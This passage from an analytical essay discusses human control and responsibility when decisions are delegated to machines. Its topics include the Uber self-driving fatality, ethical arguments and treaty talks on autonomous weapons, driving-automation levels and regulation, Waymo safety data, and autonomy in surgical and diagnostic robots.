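The investigators also found serious faults at Uber. Its software didn't account for pedestrians who crossed away from a crosswalk. When it detected an emergency, it held back hard braking for a second to avoid reacting to false alarms. Uber had disabled the car's built-in emergency braking while its own software was driving, and a few months earlier it had cut the operators in each car from two to one. The Board named the operator's inattention as the probable cause and listed Uber's poor risk assessment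 and weak supervision of its operators among the contributing factors.

Uber and Vasquez had very different outcomes under criminal law. In 2019 a county prosecutor found no basis for charging Uber. In 2020 a grand jury charged Vasquez with negligent homicide. She pleaded guilty in 2023 to a lesser charge of endangerment, and a judge sentenced her to three years of supervised probation. Uber had settled privately with members of Herzberg's family soon after the crash.

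Vasquez bore some of the blame, because watching the road was her job and she might have prevented the death by doing it. But people are likely to lose attention when they spend long periods supervising a machine that rarely needs help, and Uber was in a better position than she was to plan for that. The company could have kept the second operator or installed a system that stopped the car when its operator looked away.

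Knowledge was also divided in this case, much as Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven describe. Uber's engineers were best placed to understand how the software handled pedestrians and delayed braking, while Vasquez had the duty to intervene. Tracking also failed, because the car didn't respond properly to a person in the road or to an operator who wasn't watching.

One defence of the outcome is that criminal law judges individual conduct, and looking away from the road fits an existing offence more easily than a series of design decisions by many people does. That may explain why prosecutors charged the operator, but it doesn't show that she deserved most of the blame. Her guilt didn't reduce Uber's responsibility, since several parties can each be fully responsible for the same death.

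Some accounts of human control make absorbing blame one of the operator's functions. Calvert describes a proposal by Amoroso and Tamburrini in which the person who controls a weapon acts as a fail-safe, makes moral decisions and serves as an "accountability attractor". Giving someone that last role is fair only if she can perform the other two. The clerk at the housing office can't, because she never sees the facts that would make her refuse. If the man in hospital loses his place on the waiting list, the office's records will still show that she approved the decision.

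## Decisions that some hold must stay human

Some philosophers and lawyers think a machine should not decide who dies, even if a commander controls it in Wood's sense and it makes fewer mistakes than soldiers would. If they are right, no track record could justify letting a machine make that decision. Their main case is a weapon that, once activated, selects and attacks people by itself. As Anews' *Why is the world struggling to regulate ‘killer robots’?* (2026) explains, the person who activates such a weapon may not know which target it will strike, or when or where.

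### Dignity and the person who dies

The philosopher Peter Asaro argued in 2012 that a killing is arbitrary unless a person has considered whether it is justified in that particular case. In 2013 Christof Heyns, then the UN's special rapporteur on extrajudicial executions, asked governments to suspend work on such weapons. He later wrote that they reduce people to targets. Asaro and Heyns differ in detail, but the argument from dignity runs roughly like this:

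1. Whoever decides to kill a person, even an enemy soldier, owes that person recognition as a human being whose life has value.
2. Only someone who understands what it means to take a life can give that recognition.
3. A machine doesn't understand this.
4. So when a machine chooses who dies, nobody gives that person the recognition they were owed, even if the attack is lawful.

*Toward a Normative Model of Meaningful Human Control over Weapons Systems* (Amoroso and Tamburrini, 2021) discusses a reply by the philosopher Susanne Burri, who says that a robot following its program is no more inconsiderate than a lion hunting its prey. This seems true of the robot, but the complaint is against the people who sent it, just as employees dismissed by automatic message would resent their managers rather than the software.

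Amoroso and Tamburrini think Burri reduces a decision about someone's life to a check that the target is legitimate. Soldiers sometimes spare people they could lawfully kill. During the Spanish Civil War, George Orwell didn't shoot an enemy soldier who was running along a trench holding up his trousers, because the man looked too much like a fellow creature. A programmer could add a rule to spare soldiers in that situation, but the machine still wouldn't see the man as a fellow creature.

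The dignity argument is hard to reconcile with the use of ordinary long-range weapons. A gunner who shells a ridge 20 kilometres away doesn't know who is on it, and so can't consider them individually. If dignity requires individual consideration, artillery and most bombing violate it too. A pacifist might accept that, but most people who want to ban autonomous weapons don't want to ban artillery.

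Defenders can reply that the gunner has decided to attack the people on that ridge, at that moment, for a reason. But a commander who sends an autonomous weapon against one column of vehicles for the next ten minutes has decided about as much. The gunner's case differs more clearly from that of a weapon that searches for a long time, such as Israel's Harpy NG, which can fly over an area for up to nine hours looking for enemy radars and so may kill a crew that arrived long after anyone made a decision. The defenders' reply therefore depends on how much the human decision leaves open, and a decision to use some autonomous weapons leaves open no more than a decision to fire a shell.

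A harder question is whether dignity should outweigh lives. If a villager had a 2 percent chance of being killed by mistake by soldiers and a 1 percent chance of being killed by mistake by a machine, she would probably prefer the machine. Heyns accepted that autonomous weapons might save lives overall, but wrote that if it is inherently wrong to let a machine decide whom to kill, no level of technical competence could justify using one. That position is consistent, but under it the villager would bear twice the risk so that a person makes the decision, and she may not regard that as respect.

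### Acting for the right reasons

Purves, Jenkins and Strawser (2015), in *Autonomous Machines, Moral Judgment, and Acting for the Right Reasons*, imagine a racist who joins the army during a just war because it lets him kill people from a group he hates. He obeys every order and attacks only legitimate targets. Many people feel that something is wrong with his killings, although a decent soldier would have killed the same people. Purves and colleagues use this to argue that motives matter in war:

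1. People who kill in war should do so for the right reasons, such as stopping an unjust attack.
2. A machine can't act for reasons.
3. So a killing that a machine decides on is morally deficient in at least one respect, even if it picks the same target as a good soldier.

In *Lethal autonomous weapon systems (LAWS)*, Miller (2025) supports the second premise by distinguishing aiming at a goal from acting for its sake. He argues that a machine can aim at protecting civilians because someone programmed that goal into it, but it doesn't care about civilians or recognize that protecting them is good.

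The first premise is easier to doubt. Armies don't screen recruits for pure motives, and a frightened conscript who fires only to save himself may still act permissibly. The racist's motives may show that he is a bad person without showing that he wronged the people he killed.

A critic can also say that the commander supplies the reasons for an autonomous weapon's attack, just as she does for a torpedo's. Purves and colleagues need to show that the autonomous weapon makes a further choice that her reasons don't cover, which again depends on how much she left open. Their conclusion is also limited, because a killing that is deficient in only one respect may be better in others, and saving enough innocent lives could outweigh the deficiency.

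### Judgment that rules cannot capture

Purves and colleagues also argue that moral judgment cannot be written down as a list of rules. Miller makes a related case from the laws of war, which forbid attacks on civilians and attacks that would do them excessive harm compared with the military advantage. Together, their reasoning gives this argument:

1. Applying these laws takes moral judgment.
2. No set of rules fully captures good moral judgment.
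3. Machines depend on rules, or on measurable features that stand in for moral ones.
4. So machines will get some cases wrong that a competent and conscientious person would get right.

Miller contrasts war with chess, which has a fixed board, precise rules and a finite number of moves. In war, soldiers must decide what counts as militarily necessary, which partly depends on what is morally at stake in winning the battle. The meaning of the principles also changes with technology and circumstances.

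He gives an example of a rule a machine could follow: shoot only at two-legged figures that carry weapons, wear light blue uniforms and aren't close to other two-legged figures. This might work well in an empty trench system. But a machine following it could also kill a soldier who is trying to surrender with his rifle still on his shoulder, because the rule has no exception for surrender.

One reply is that modern AI systems learn from examples instead of following a written list, so the second premise may not limit them. Miller answers that a learning system only gets better at detecting the stand-ins. He thinks machines will probably never match the judgments of competent commanders in real battles, but this is a prediction about performance that evidence could disprove. Someone who finds a machine's decisions consistently better than a soldier's would have little reason to accept this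 argument, though the arguments from dignity and motive would be unaffected.

Amoroso and Tamburrini offer a more cautious version. Machines and people make different kinds of mistakes. In adversarial tests, researchers got image classifiers to mistake school buses for ostriches and turtles for rifles. A weapon could perform better than soldiers on average and still attack a school bus that any soldier would have recognized. This is a good reason to have a person check the machine's targets, if that person has time to look.

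### Arkin's case for machines that fight lawfully

The roboticist Ronald Arkin bases his argument on how soldiers behave. In a US Army survey in Iraq in 2006, fewer than half of the soldiers and marines agreed that noncombatants should be treated with dignity and respect, and about a tenth said they had mistreated some. Unlike robots, soldiers get frightened, angry and tired, and sometimes want revenge. A robot also needn't protect its own life, so it can wait longer before shooting at someone who may be a civilian.

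To make such restraint reliable, Arkin designed a component he called an *ethical governor*, after the device that keeps a steam engine from running too fast. It sits between the part of the robot that proposes an attack and the weapon itself, and works in four steps:

1. The robot's planning software proposes to use lethal force.
2. The governor compares the proposal with prohibitions drawn from the laws of war and the mission's rules of engagement. If the attack would break any of them, the robot can't fire.
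3. It checks that the robot's orders positively require force against this target. Without such an order, the robot doesn't fire even if nothing forbids it.
4. It estimates the harm to civilians for the available weapons and firing positions, and looks for an option whose harm is proportionate to the target's military value. If it finds none, the robot holds its fire.

One of Arkin's simulated scenarios drew on an incident in Afghanistan in which American forces chose not to fire on Taliban fighters gathered in a cemetery. A governor can handle this case well because cemeteries are marked on maps. It is much harder to establish from sensor data that a man is surrendering or that a crowd is attending a wedding. The fourth step also requires a figure for how much civilian harm a target justifies, so someone has to make the judgment that Miller thinks no formula can capture.

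Arkin called these problems "daunting", did not take success for granted, and supported a moratorium until machines could meet the standard. His argument is a good answer to people who compare robots with ideal soldiers. But armies can improve their training and discipline as well as their machines, and Amoroso and Tamburrini conclude that foreseeable autonomous weapons would still do worse than well-trained, conscientious soldiers in many situations.

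### A ban, an approval or a duty of care

The arguments differ most in what they imply if Arkin turns out to be right.

| Argument | If the machine makes fewer mistakes than soldiers | The most it supports |
|---|---|---|
| Dignity | It still applies in full | A ban on weapons that choose which people to attack |
| Right reasons | It still applies, but saved lives can outweigh it | Human approval wherever waiting would cost few lives |
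| Judgment beyond rules | It loses most of its force | Approval in unpredictable settings, and elsewhere a duty of care over place, time and type of target |

None of these arguments gives much reason to worry about a machine that shoots down an incoming shell, because a shell has no dignity and identifying one takes little moral judgment. The dignity argument also requires more than human approval, because an officer who spends only a few seconds on each target before accepting a computer's list gives the people on it hardly more recognition than the computer did.

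Arkin's case is also weaker against requiring human approval than it first appears. Suppose that in 10,000 encounters at a checkpoint, soldiers deciding alone would wrongly kill ten people and a machine would wrongly kill six. If a soldier must approve each of the machine's shots and refuses a third of the wrong ones, the number falls to four. A person who can only block shots can't add wrongful killings of this kind. But approval causes delay, and soldiers may refuse shots that were justified, either of which could get soldiers or the people they protect killed. The machine's better accuracy is therefore a reason not to let soldiers decide alone, but it counts against requiring their approval only when those risks are high.

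### Sentencing and ending treatment

A judge usually has weeks to decide on a sentence, so the need for speed can't justify leaving the decision to a machine. The argument from dignity also seems stronger in court than in war. When a judge sentences an offender, the judge expresses the community's condemnation of what he did, and he can answer back, ask for mercy or show remorse. A machine could calculate the same prison term, but it couldn't condemn him or be moved by what he says. In 2016 the Wisconsin Supreme Court ruled that judges may consider a computer's risk score but may not use it to determine how severe a sentence should be.

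Motive also matters more in sentencing than in war. We would overturn a correct sentence if the judge had taken a bribe to impose it, but a soldier's hatred of his enemy doesn't usually make a lawful attack a crime. But offenders also have a strong interest in accurate and consistent sentences. If judges give some groups much longer sentences for the same offence, software that reveals this could protect an offender's dignity better than an unaided judge would. A sensible rule would let software inform or challenge the judge's decision but require the judge to hear the offender and give her own reasons. The right to human review in data-protection law reflects a similar concern about less serious decisions.

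Ending medical treatment differs from killing in war because a patient could agree in advance to let software help interpret her wishes, while an enemy soldier never agrees to let a machine decide whether he lives. Shalowitz, Garrett-Mayer and Wendler found in a 2006 review that relatives and other surrogates correctly predicted patients' treatment preferences only 68 percent of the time. If software were clearly more accurate, ignoring its predictions would disrespect the patient.

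That supports consulting the software but not letting it switch off the patient's ventilator. Doctors may have misunderstood her chances of recovery, her wishes may have changed, and her family may have information that the software lacks. Waiting a few hours for a person to consider the decision usually does little harm compared with a mistake that nobody can undo. The argument for an absolute rule is weaker if she gave clear and informed instructions that a machine should act without human approval, because the dignity at stake is hers.

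### Strong control unless states agree otherwise

Amoroso and Tamburrini take a position between a ban and permission. They want people to act as fail-safes, make the moral decisions and answer for attacks. To ensure this, they define five levels of human control, adapted from the roboticist Noel Sharkey, and set a strict default.

| Level | How the weapon works | When it is acceptable |
|---|---|---|
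| 1 | A person selects the target and starts the attack | By default |
| 2 | A program suggests several targets and a person chooses | By default |
| 3 | A program selects targets and a person must approve them | By exception, for targets people have planned in advance, or in places without civilians such as deserts or the high seas |
| 4 | A program selects and attacks targets, and a person can veto | By exception, for defence against objects such as shells and missiles |
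| 5 | A program selects and attacks targets with no further human involvement | Not acceptable, unless limits on time and space are so tight that the decision is still clearly a person's |

By default, the person here has to help choose the target. Approving a target the machine has chosen, which many people regard as the model of human control, is only an exception. The default fits the evidence on automation bias, since an officer who compares several targets has to think about at least some of their differences.

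States would have to agree on each exception and write it as an "if-then" rule. The "if" part covers what the weapon attacks, where it operates and how it works. For example, if a system only defends against objects and works in a sufficiently predictable setting, then a supervisor with a veto is enough. Features that make a weapon harder to predict, such as long searches, learned behaviour or operation in swarms, are reasons to keep the default.

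The British Brimstone missile is a borderline case. In one mode, an operator marks out a "kill box" that they must believe contains targets, and the missile selects which one to hit. Amoroso and Tamburrini would not make an exception for this mode. They note that an earlier version could only work this way, and that the Royal Air Force found it incompatible with its rules of engagement in Afghanistan and had it modified so that people could select targets with a laser. They do accept a salvo of missiles that divides up a specific line of tanks, because a person has already decided to destroy every tank in the line.

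The framework handles differences between weapons well, but it depends heavily on diplomacy. If every exception needs international agreement, a hostile state could hold up permission for a defence against its own new missiles. A country under attack would probably use the defence anyway. Reversing the default would also be dangerous, because states could then field any weapon that nobody had yet agreed to forbid.

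### Weapons that someone can still stop

Miller also wants to prohibit human-out-of-the-loop weapons. He prefers weapons that wait for a person wherever those can do the job, but accepts some on-the-loop weapons in three situations:

- People have enough time and information to judge each attack and override it.
- So many attackers arrive at once that nobody could judge each one, but a person can refuse to start the defence or stop it at any point.
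- A single attacker arrives too fast for a reliable human judgment. Civilians nearby are likely to be hurt if the weapon fires, but far more will die if it doesn't.

He describes the last two as moral dilemmas whose answers may depend on the setting. In his view, commanders who deploy such a weapon are jointly responsible for what it does, and he would use this joint responsibility to close responsibility gaps. He thinks a weapon that can learn may still be acceptable if it can't learn during a mission, has little firepower and a short range, and is used where no civilians are near.

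The two positions differ on how to respond to a mass attack by piloted enemy fighters. Amoroso and Tamburrini would let a supervised system fire by itself only at objects, so it could not shoot down piloted aircraft by itself. Miller might allow it to do so if no slower defence would work. He acknowledges that the system could misidentify an ally's aircraft as hostile, as a Patriot battery did with the Tornado in 2003.

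An enemy can jam a drone's radio link, which is an obvious military reason to design a weapon that nobody can override, though Miller says it is hard to see why anyone would. A drone that needs the link to accept a veto must either abandon its attack when it loses contact or attack with no chance of a veto. Miller's third situation also makes the distinction he wants to draw harder to defend, because a stop button adds little when nobody has time to judge. The justification for firing then comes from the disaster it prevents and the care taken beforehand.

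### What the Pentagon requires

The US Defense Department issued Directive 3000.09, on autonomy in weapons, in 2012 and revised it in January 2023. The revised directive requires designs that let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". It doesn't require a person to approve each attack, and the appropriate level can vary with the weapon and its use.

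Under the 2023 text, senior officials must review most autonomous weapons before formal development and again before fielding. Some are exempt, including supervised systems that select only objects as targets and defend bases, ships and vehicles against attacks too fast or too numerous for people to handle. The deputy secretary can waive the review in cases of urgent military need.

The directive's exemption for defensive systems resembles Amoroso and Tamburrini's fourth level, and they praised the 2012 version for treating different weapons differently. The main difference is that their proposal requires other states to agree to an exception, while under the directive American officials can approve a new weapon themselves. Amoroso and Tamburrini consider this a major flaw of national reviews, because a weapon that fails today could pass after a policy change.

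### The agreement of September 2026

International talks take place under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a 1980 treaty whose protocols restrict weapons such as mines and ban blinding lasers. On September 4, 2026, its expert group adopted "elements of an instrument", the building blocks of a possible agreement.

The elements include the group's first agreed description of a lethal autonomous weapon. In the United Nations transcript *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*, the American delegation said the group had long been unable to agree on one. The description depends on what a system can do, regardless of what its designers intended. In another United Nations transcript, the group's chair explained that if soldiers pick out a particular enemy formation, it counts as a "specific group of targets" chosen by people, but if they name only a class of targets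 and the system decides which members to attack, the description covers the system. Amoroso and Tamburrini draw much the same distinction between the row of tanks and the kill box.

The wording on human control changed during the talks. The draft *CCW GGE LAWS Rolling Text status 18 December 2025* used the phrase "context-appropriate human judgement and control". The United States had objected that the phrase was a new term and not a requirement of humanitarian law, according to Reaching Critical Will's *CCW Report, Vol. 13, No. 3*. In September 2026, delegates described the agreed concepts as "control and human judgment", so that "human" qualifies only the second noun. Earlier that week, in its statement *Convention on Conventional Weapons Group of Governmental Experts on Lethal Autonomous Weapons* (2026), Human Rights Watch had urged states to attach "human" to both nouns.

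The chair said the elements require control and human judgment to ensure compliance with the law that applies in armed conflict. Italy added that people can exercise them "directly or indirectly", which leaves room for weapons that people authorize in advance. Türkiye stated for the record that it understands the phrase to create no new legal standard and not to require constant direct control.

Human Rights Watch welcomed the affirmation of human control but called the final report "significantly watered down", and named Russia and the United States among the states that had insisted on changes. It says the final text:

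- removed references to the design and development of weapons;
- narrowed the scope from all international law to humanitarian law, which leaves out human rights law;
- cut the reference to ethical considerations;
- dropped references to predictability, reliability, explainability and traceability.

Among the other delegations, Panama regretted the lack of practical guidance on how to apply human judgment and control. France said that limits on a system's ability to change its own mission parameters needed further work.

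Cutting the reference to ethics matters for the arguments about dignity and motive. The remaining text, as the chair described it, calls for human judgment because that judgment helps people obey the law. If Arkin's robots ever obeyed the law better without human judgment, that reason would weaken. Someone who thinks a person must decide regardless of the results would need a different text.

### An instrument that may or may not bind

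On November 21, 2026, the convention's review conference gave the expert group two more years to develop an instrument. The states have not decided whether it will be legally binding, and the group can recommend whether it should be a binding protocol. According to Yeni Şafak's *Countries agree at UN talks to develop international 'killer robots' pact*, some delegations objected to the word "negotiate", and the conference settled on "develop".

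The United States and Russia both opposed a binding agreement. In September the American delegation praised the new wording on human judgment and asked for several more years to work out how existing law applies to these weapons. Russia said existing law fully covers them and that it saw no convincing case for new restrictions. It accepts that human control helps ensure compliance, but wants each state to choose the form of control. It also thinks autonomous weapons could reduce the harm in war, which is close to what Arkin hopes.

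The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) wants binding rules but not a ban on every autonomous weapon. Its *A Key Opportunity to Prevent the Development of Unacceptable Autonomous Weapons* proposes prohibiting unpredictable weapons and those that target people directly. For the rest, it would limit the types of target and the area, duration and scale of use. The prohibition on targeting people fits the dignity argument, while the other limits are closer to a duty of care. Anews reported that after the conference the ICRC regretted the missed opportunity and noted that 163 states had supported negotiations in a UN General Assembly committee the month before.

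Within the convention, Human Rights Watch counted 76 states in favour of negotiations by September. Seventy of them were among the 128 parties with a vote. Austria said another round of mere discussion would solve nothing. Switzerland wanted a binding instrument but was open to combining it with political commitments. Stop Killer Robots, a coalition of campaign groups, wants to prohibit weapons that target people or that people can't meaningfully control, and to regulate others.

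A majority isn't enough, because the convention works by consensus. Treaty supporters could negotiate elsewhere, as states did when they banned anti-personnel mines in 1997. They would probably get stricter rules but might lose the countries with the most advanced weapons. India, South Korea and South Africa warned in September against splitting the talks, and South Africa did so while calling for a treaty.

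## How robots on roads, in hospitals and in homes are granted autonomy

Governments have moved faster on civilian machines than on weapons. Driverless taxis already decide when to brake for a child, and software in doctors' offices decides whether a patient with diabetes needs to see an eye specialist. In each field, someone delegated a specific decision to the machine, usually after asking for evidence, and left somebody responsible for any harm.

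### Who watches the road and who takes over

Carmakers describe automation in six levels, which the engineering association SAE International first published in 2014. Its *Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to Driving Automation Systems* (2021) defines each level by the roles that a design expects the person and the system to play. A car's level therefore records what its designers intend, even if the car is badly built.

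| Level | Who drives | Who must watch the road | Who must take over in trouble |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | The person, perhaps with warnings | The person | The person |
| 1 | The person, with help on either steering or speed | The person | The person |
| 2 | The car steers and controls its speed under supervision | The person, constantly | The person, with or without a warning |
| 3 | The car, in certain conditions | The car | The person, when the car asks |
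| 4 | The car, in certain conditions | The car | The car, by reaching a safe state |
| 5 | The car, everywhere | The car | The car |

A person using a level 2 system is still driving, even with her feet off the pedals and her hands off the wheel, according to PAVE (2026), a group that educates the public about automated vehicles. Level 2 systems are widely available. Level 3 cars are very rare and level 5 cars don't exist, according to *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026) by the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, a research body that American insurers fund.

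A level 4 car needs no supervisor on board, but it works only within its *operational design domain*, meaning the roads, speeds, weather and other conditions its maker has specified.

### The ten seconds of level 3

If a level 3 car travelling at 100 km/h gives its driver ten seconds to take over, it covers about 280 metres in that time. During those ten seconds, the driver has to put down her book, look up, work out what the cars around her are doing, and find out why she needs to take over.

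Ten seconds is a realistic time to allow a driver to take back control. A 2020 United Nations regulation normally requires automated lane-keeping systems to wait that long for the driver before beginning an emergency stop. SAE International's *J3016* (2016), an earlier edition of the standard that defines the levels of driving automation, requires a level 3 system to keep driving for only "at least several seconds" after asking the driver to take over. If a car travelling at 100 km/h gives four seconds and the driver needs ten, it travels another 167 metres with nobody properly in control.

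Level 3 driving automation is ethically the hardest level because it lets the driver stop paying attention and then makes her responsible when she knows least about the situation. At level 2 she has a clear duty to watch the road, though it is hard to keep up for hours, and at level 4 she has no such duty. At level 3 she may be blamed for responding to a takeover request in twelve seconds instead of ten, even though the design allowed her to stop watching the road.

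Level 3 makes responsibility harder to assign fairly than level 2 does, even if it causes fewer crashes. A defender of level 3 could say that level 2 is probably more dangerous, since it relies on constant attention, which people can't sustain, and may give no warning when that attention is needed. The operator in Uber's fatal crash had to supervise the car in this way.

Engineers can remove much of the problem by designing the car to stop safely if the driver fails to take over. With gentle braking of 4 metres per second squared, a car can stop from 100 km/h in about seven seconds and 96 metres, well within the ten-second handover. A car that can always reach a safe state without its driver is, in practice, level 4. This is hard to achieve because a car stopped in a motorway lane is a hazard, and the fault that prompted the takeover request may also have damaged the car's ability to stop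 safely.

Drivers also have to know which level is active. *Beyond Levels of Automation* (Flemisch, Herzberger and colleagues, 2024) finds the levels useful for engineers but not clear enough for users, who can tell only a limited number of modes apart. A car that offers levels 0, 2 and 3 has several possible handovers, and a driver who mistakes level 2 for level 3 may stop watching the road when the car still needs them to watch it. The paper therefore advises against giving users every technically possible level.

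### Germany's twenty rules

In 2016, Germany's transport minister appointed a commission that included lawyers, philosophers, engineers, car company executives and a Catholic bishop. The Ethics Commission on Automated and Connected Driving (2017) produced 20 rules, several of which concern who may let a car drive itself:

- **Rules 2 and 3.** The state must license and monitor automated driving. It may license a system only if the system promises to cause less harm than human drivers, but it needn't wait for a system that never causes any.
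- **Rules 10 and 11.** Accountability shifts from the motorist to the makers and operators, and to the bodies that decide on roads, policy and law. Makers or operators must keep improving cars they have already delivered, where this is reasonable.
- **Rule 16.** It must be clear at every moment whether the person or the car is responsible for control, and the car should record handovers.
- **Rule 17.** Designers must make abrupt handovers almost unnecessary.
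- **Rule 19.** In an emergency, the car must reach a safe condition without human help.

Rules 17 and 19 together remove most of the objections to level 3, but they do so by requiring level 3 cars to behave like level 4 cars.

The commission also considered cars that can't avoid hurting someone. Under rule 9, a car may not choose between people by age, sex or health, and it may not sacrifice one person to save several. Yet general programming that reduces the number of injuries "may be justifiable". The commission compares this with vaccination, which can harm a few people but is in everyone's interest before anyone knows who those people will be.

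That comparison holds only if the programming lowers the risk equally for every road user, which it may not do. A rule that steers cars away from groups would protect people who walk in groups more than someone who usually walks alone. The members couldn't agree on what a car should do when several people are already in danger and it can't save them all.

Under the commission's Rule 6, introducing safer automated cars may be a moral duty, but the commission thinks better safety alone can't justify a government forcing people to use them instead of driving themselves.

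The commission treats a death caused by an automated car as a wrong, but would not hold the maker liable if the maker had done everything reasonable to prevent it. It draws the same conclusion about faulty airbags. This seems fair to makers, but it leaves no one at fault to pay the victim's family, so compensation has to come from insurance or the state.

### A careful and competent driver

Britain's *Automated Vehicles Act 2024* is stricter, requiring the transport secretary to apply a "self-driving test" before authorizing a vehicle. To pass, the vehicle must be able to travel without anyone monitoring it or its surroundings in order to intervene immediately. A level 2 car fails however well it drives, because it needs a driver to monitor it.

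The vehicle must also travel safely and with an acceptably low risk of breaking traffic law. The transport secretary must publish principles for judging safety. Under the Act's section on the *Statement of safety principles* (2024), these must aim for authorized vehicles to be at least as safe as "careful and competent human drivers". Lewis Silkin's *UK government consults on safety principles for automated vehicles* (2026) describes a second aim of making British roads safer than they would have been without self-driving vehicles.

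A car that drives better than the average person but worse than a careful driver could meet the second aim but fail the first. The British test blocks such a car, while German rule 2 seems to allow it.

While an authorized car drives itself, its user is not responsible for the driving, as Ashfords' *Automated Vehicles Act 2024* explains. Under an earlier British law, the insurer pays the victim first and can then recover the money from whoever was at fault.

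The UK government was still consulting on the principles in June 2026. According to its *Automated Vehicles* consultation, they don't cover the handover of control back to a person, which other parts of the regulatory system are meant to deal with. The standard that sounds strictest therefore doesn't cover the riskiest moment of level 3.

### What the crash data support

In the United States, states decide whether driverless cars may enter service, and no federal agency approves the cars beforehand. In California, a company needs permission from both the Department of Motor Vehicles and the Public Utilities Commission to carry paying passengers without a driver. Much of the best evidence about safety has therefore come after companies received permission to operate.

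The most useful independent study covers Waymo, the robotaxi company owned by Google's parent, Alphabet. *Rise of the machines* (Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger, 2026) compared about 50 million driverless miles between 2021 and 2024 with 222 billion miles driven by humans in the same places and years. Companies had to report even trivial scrapes, while people leave about half of all crashes unreported. To make the comparison fairer, the researchers read each company report and kept only crashes that a reasonable person would have reported to the police, or that were doubtful cases.

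| | Waymo | Human drivers | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Crashes per million miles | 1.28 | 4.06 | 68% lower |
| Injury crashes per million miles | 0.28 | 1.49 | 81% lower |
| Running into the car in front, per million miles | 0.04 | 0.43 | 91% lower |

Someone who drives 12,000 miles a year would crash about every 21 years at the human rate and every 65 years at Waymo's. The comparison is again with the average driver. The study can't show that Waymo meets the British standard, because nobody has measured the crash rate of careful and competent drivers on the same streets.

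The results also varied by city. Waymo's crash rate was 76 percent lower than the human rate in Phoenix but only 35 percent lower in San Francisco, and it was slightly higher in Austin, where Waymo had just two crashes. For crashes involving cyclists, the best estimate was 19 percent above the human rate, but with only three crashes, the true rate could be anywhere from 62 percent lower to well over three times as high.

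Waymo had no fatal crashes in those 50 million miles. We would expect 1.1 at the human rate, but a fleet exactly as deadly as human drivers would still have about a one in three chance of having none. The mileage is therefore too low to show statistically whether Waymo's fatality rate differs from that of human drivers.

The injury figure also slightly overstates how well the cars drive, because nearly half of the Waymo vehicles in these crashes were empty. Empty cars put fewer people at risk, which is a real benefit but not a result of better driving. Jang (2026), in *Where ADS Crashes Differ*, estimates that empty cars account for about 42 percent of the apparent gap in severity between driverless and human crashes.

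Only Waymo publishes enough mileage data to calculate crash rates per mile. Jang instead compares the types of crash, which requires no mileage data and so can include other companies. Single-vehicle crashes and crashes in which one car turns across another's path made up a much smaller share of driverless crashes than of human ones. In the more serious rear-end crashes, driverless cars hit another vehicle about 12 times for every 100 times another vehicle hit them. These results don't show how often the other companies' cars crash.

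Studies covering more miles had similar results. Jang reports that Kusano and colleagues examined 56.7 million driverless miles and found the largest reduction in crashes between vehicles at intersections. *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift* (2026) addresses the objection that robotaxis do better simply because they are newer cars. It cites an analysis of insurance claims over 25.3 million miles, in which injury claims were 92 percent lower than for all drivers and 90 percent lower than for drivers of recent models. Waymo staff worked on both the crash study and the claims analysis, which is why the IIHS result matters, although Teoh and colleagues published it as a preprint before peer review.

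### A safe average and a stopped school bus

A self-driving car can crash less often than human drivers and still repeatedly mishandle one kind of situation. In Austin, the school district documented 19 cases of Waymo cars illegally passing school buses, including one while a student was crossing the street. Waymo recalled the software in December 2025. The Straits Times' *US opens probe into Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations* (2026) reports that the federal safety regulator opened an inquiry into 2,895 vehicles in November because most of the violations came after the company said it had finished the fix. Waymo says it has had no citations since March.

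These cars might still pass Germany's second rule on their overall balance of harm. They could fail the British test, though, because it requires a car to drive legally as well as safely.

Permission for driverless cars can be limited by place and time, as three responses to problems with Waymo's cars show. Austin's school district asked the company to keep its cars off the roads while children travel to and from school. California barred Waymo from the state's freeways after its cars drove into closed construction zones, according to Albeu's *SHBA-ja heton Waymo-n pasi robotaksitë dyshohet se nuk ndalojnë pranë autobusëve shkollorë* (2026). Waymo itself removed high-risk roads from its service area after an empty car entered a flooded road in San Antonio.

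Head Topics' *NHTSA Questions Waymo School Bus Fix* (2026) describes a car that stopped behind a school bus in January, then drove on after a remote worker mistakenly confirmed that no children were present. If this account is right, asking a person about this one action was the right choice, but the worker's approval made things worse.

### What a surgeon still commands

In 2017 Guang-Zhong Yang and colleagues proposed a similar scale for medical robots in the journal *Science Robotics*.

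| Level | What the robot does | What the surgeon does |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Copies the surgeon's movements | Makes every movement |
| 1 | Guides or restrains an instrument | Keeps continuous control |
| 2 | Performs a task, such as a row of stitches | Starts the task and supervises it |
| 3 | Proposes a plan and carries it out | Chooses or approves the plan |
| 4 | Makes medical decisions | Supervises |
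| 5 | Performs a whole operation | Nothing |

At level 3 in surgery, the surgeon approves the plan before the robot starts, when she has time to think, whereas at level 3 on the road, the driver has to step in after something has gone wrong.

Hospitals mostly use robots near the bottom of the scale. Lee and colleagues reviewed 49 surgical robots that the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) cleared between 2015 and 2023, and put 86 percent at level 1 and only 6 percent at level 3. In a knee replacement with TSolution One, a robot at the higher levels, the surgeon decides which cuts to make using a scan of the patient's leg. The robot then mills the bone by itself while she watches with a stop button in reach.

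In July 2025, Kim and colleagues at Johns Hopkins University reported that a research robot trained on recordings of surgery had clipped and cut the duct and artery of a gallbladder, a stage of surgery made up of 17 tasks. It chose its movements and corrected its own mistakes without a surgeon taking over, and it succeeded on all eight pig gallbladders. The organs were not in living animals, so they didn't bleed or move with breathing. With only eight trials, the true failure rate could still be as high as about 31 percent, which would be too high for use on patients.

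The FDA approves medical devices but doesn't license doctors. It usually approves a new device after the maker has shown that it is substantially equivalent to one already on the market. Yang and colleagues noted that a robot at the highest levels of autonomy would be both a device and something close to a practising doctor, and no single regulator is set up to judge both. For now, the surgeon and the hospital are responsible for poor judgment, and the maker is responsible for a defective machine.

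### A diagnosis without a doctor

Diabetes can damage the retina before a patient notices anything, and many patients never get the yearly exam that would detect the damage. In April 2018 the FDA authorized software called IDx-DR to screen for it. This was the first system allowed to give a screening result without a clinician interpreting the image. A staff member photographs both eyes, and the software either refers the patient to a specialist or recommends another test in 12 months.

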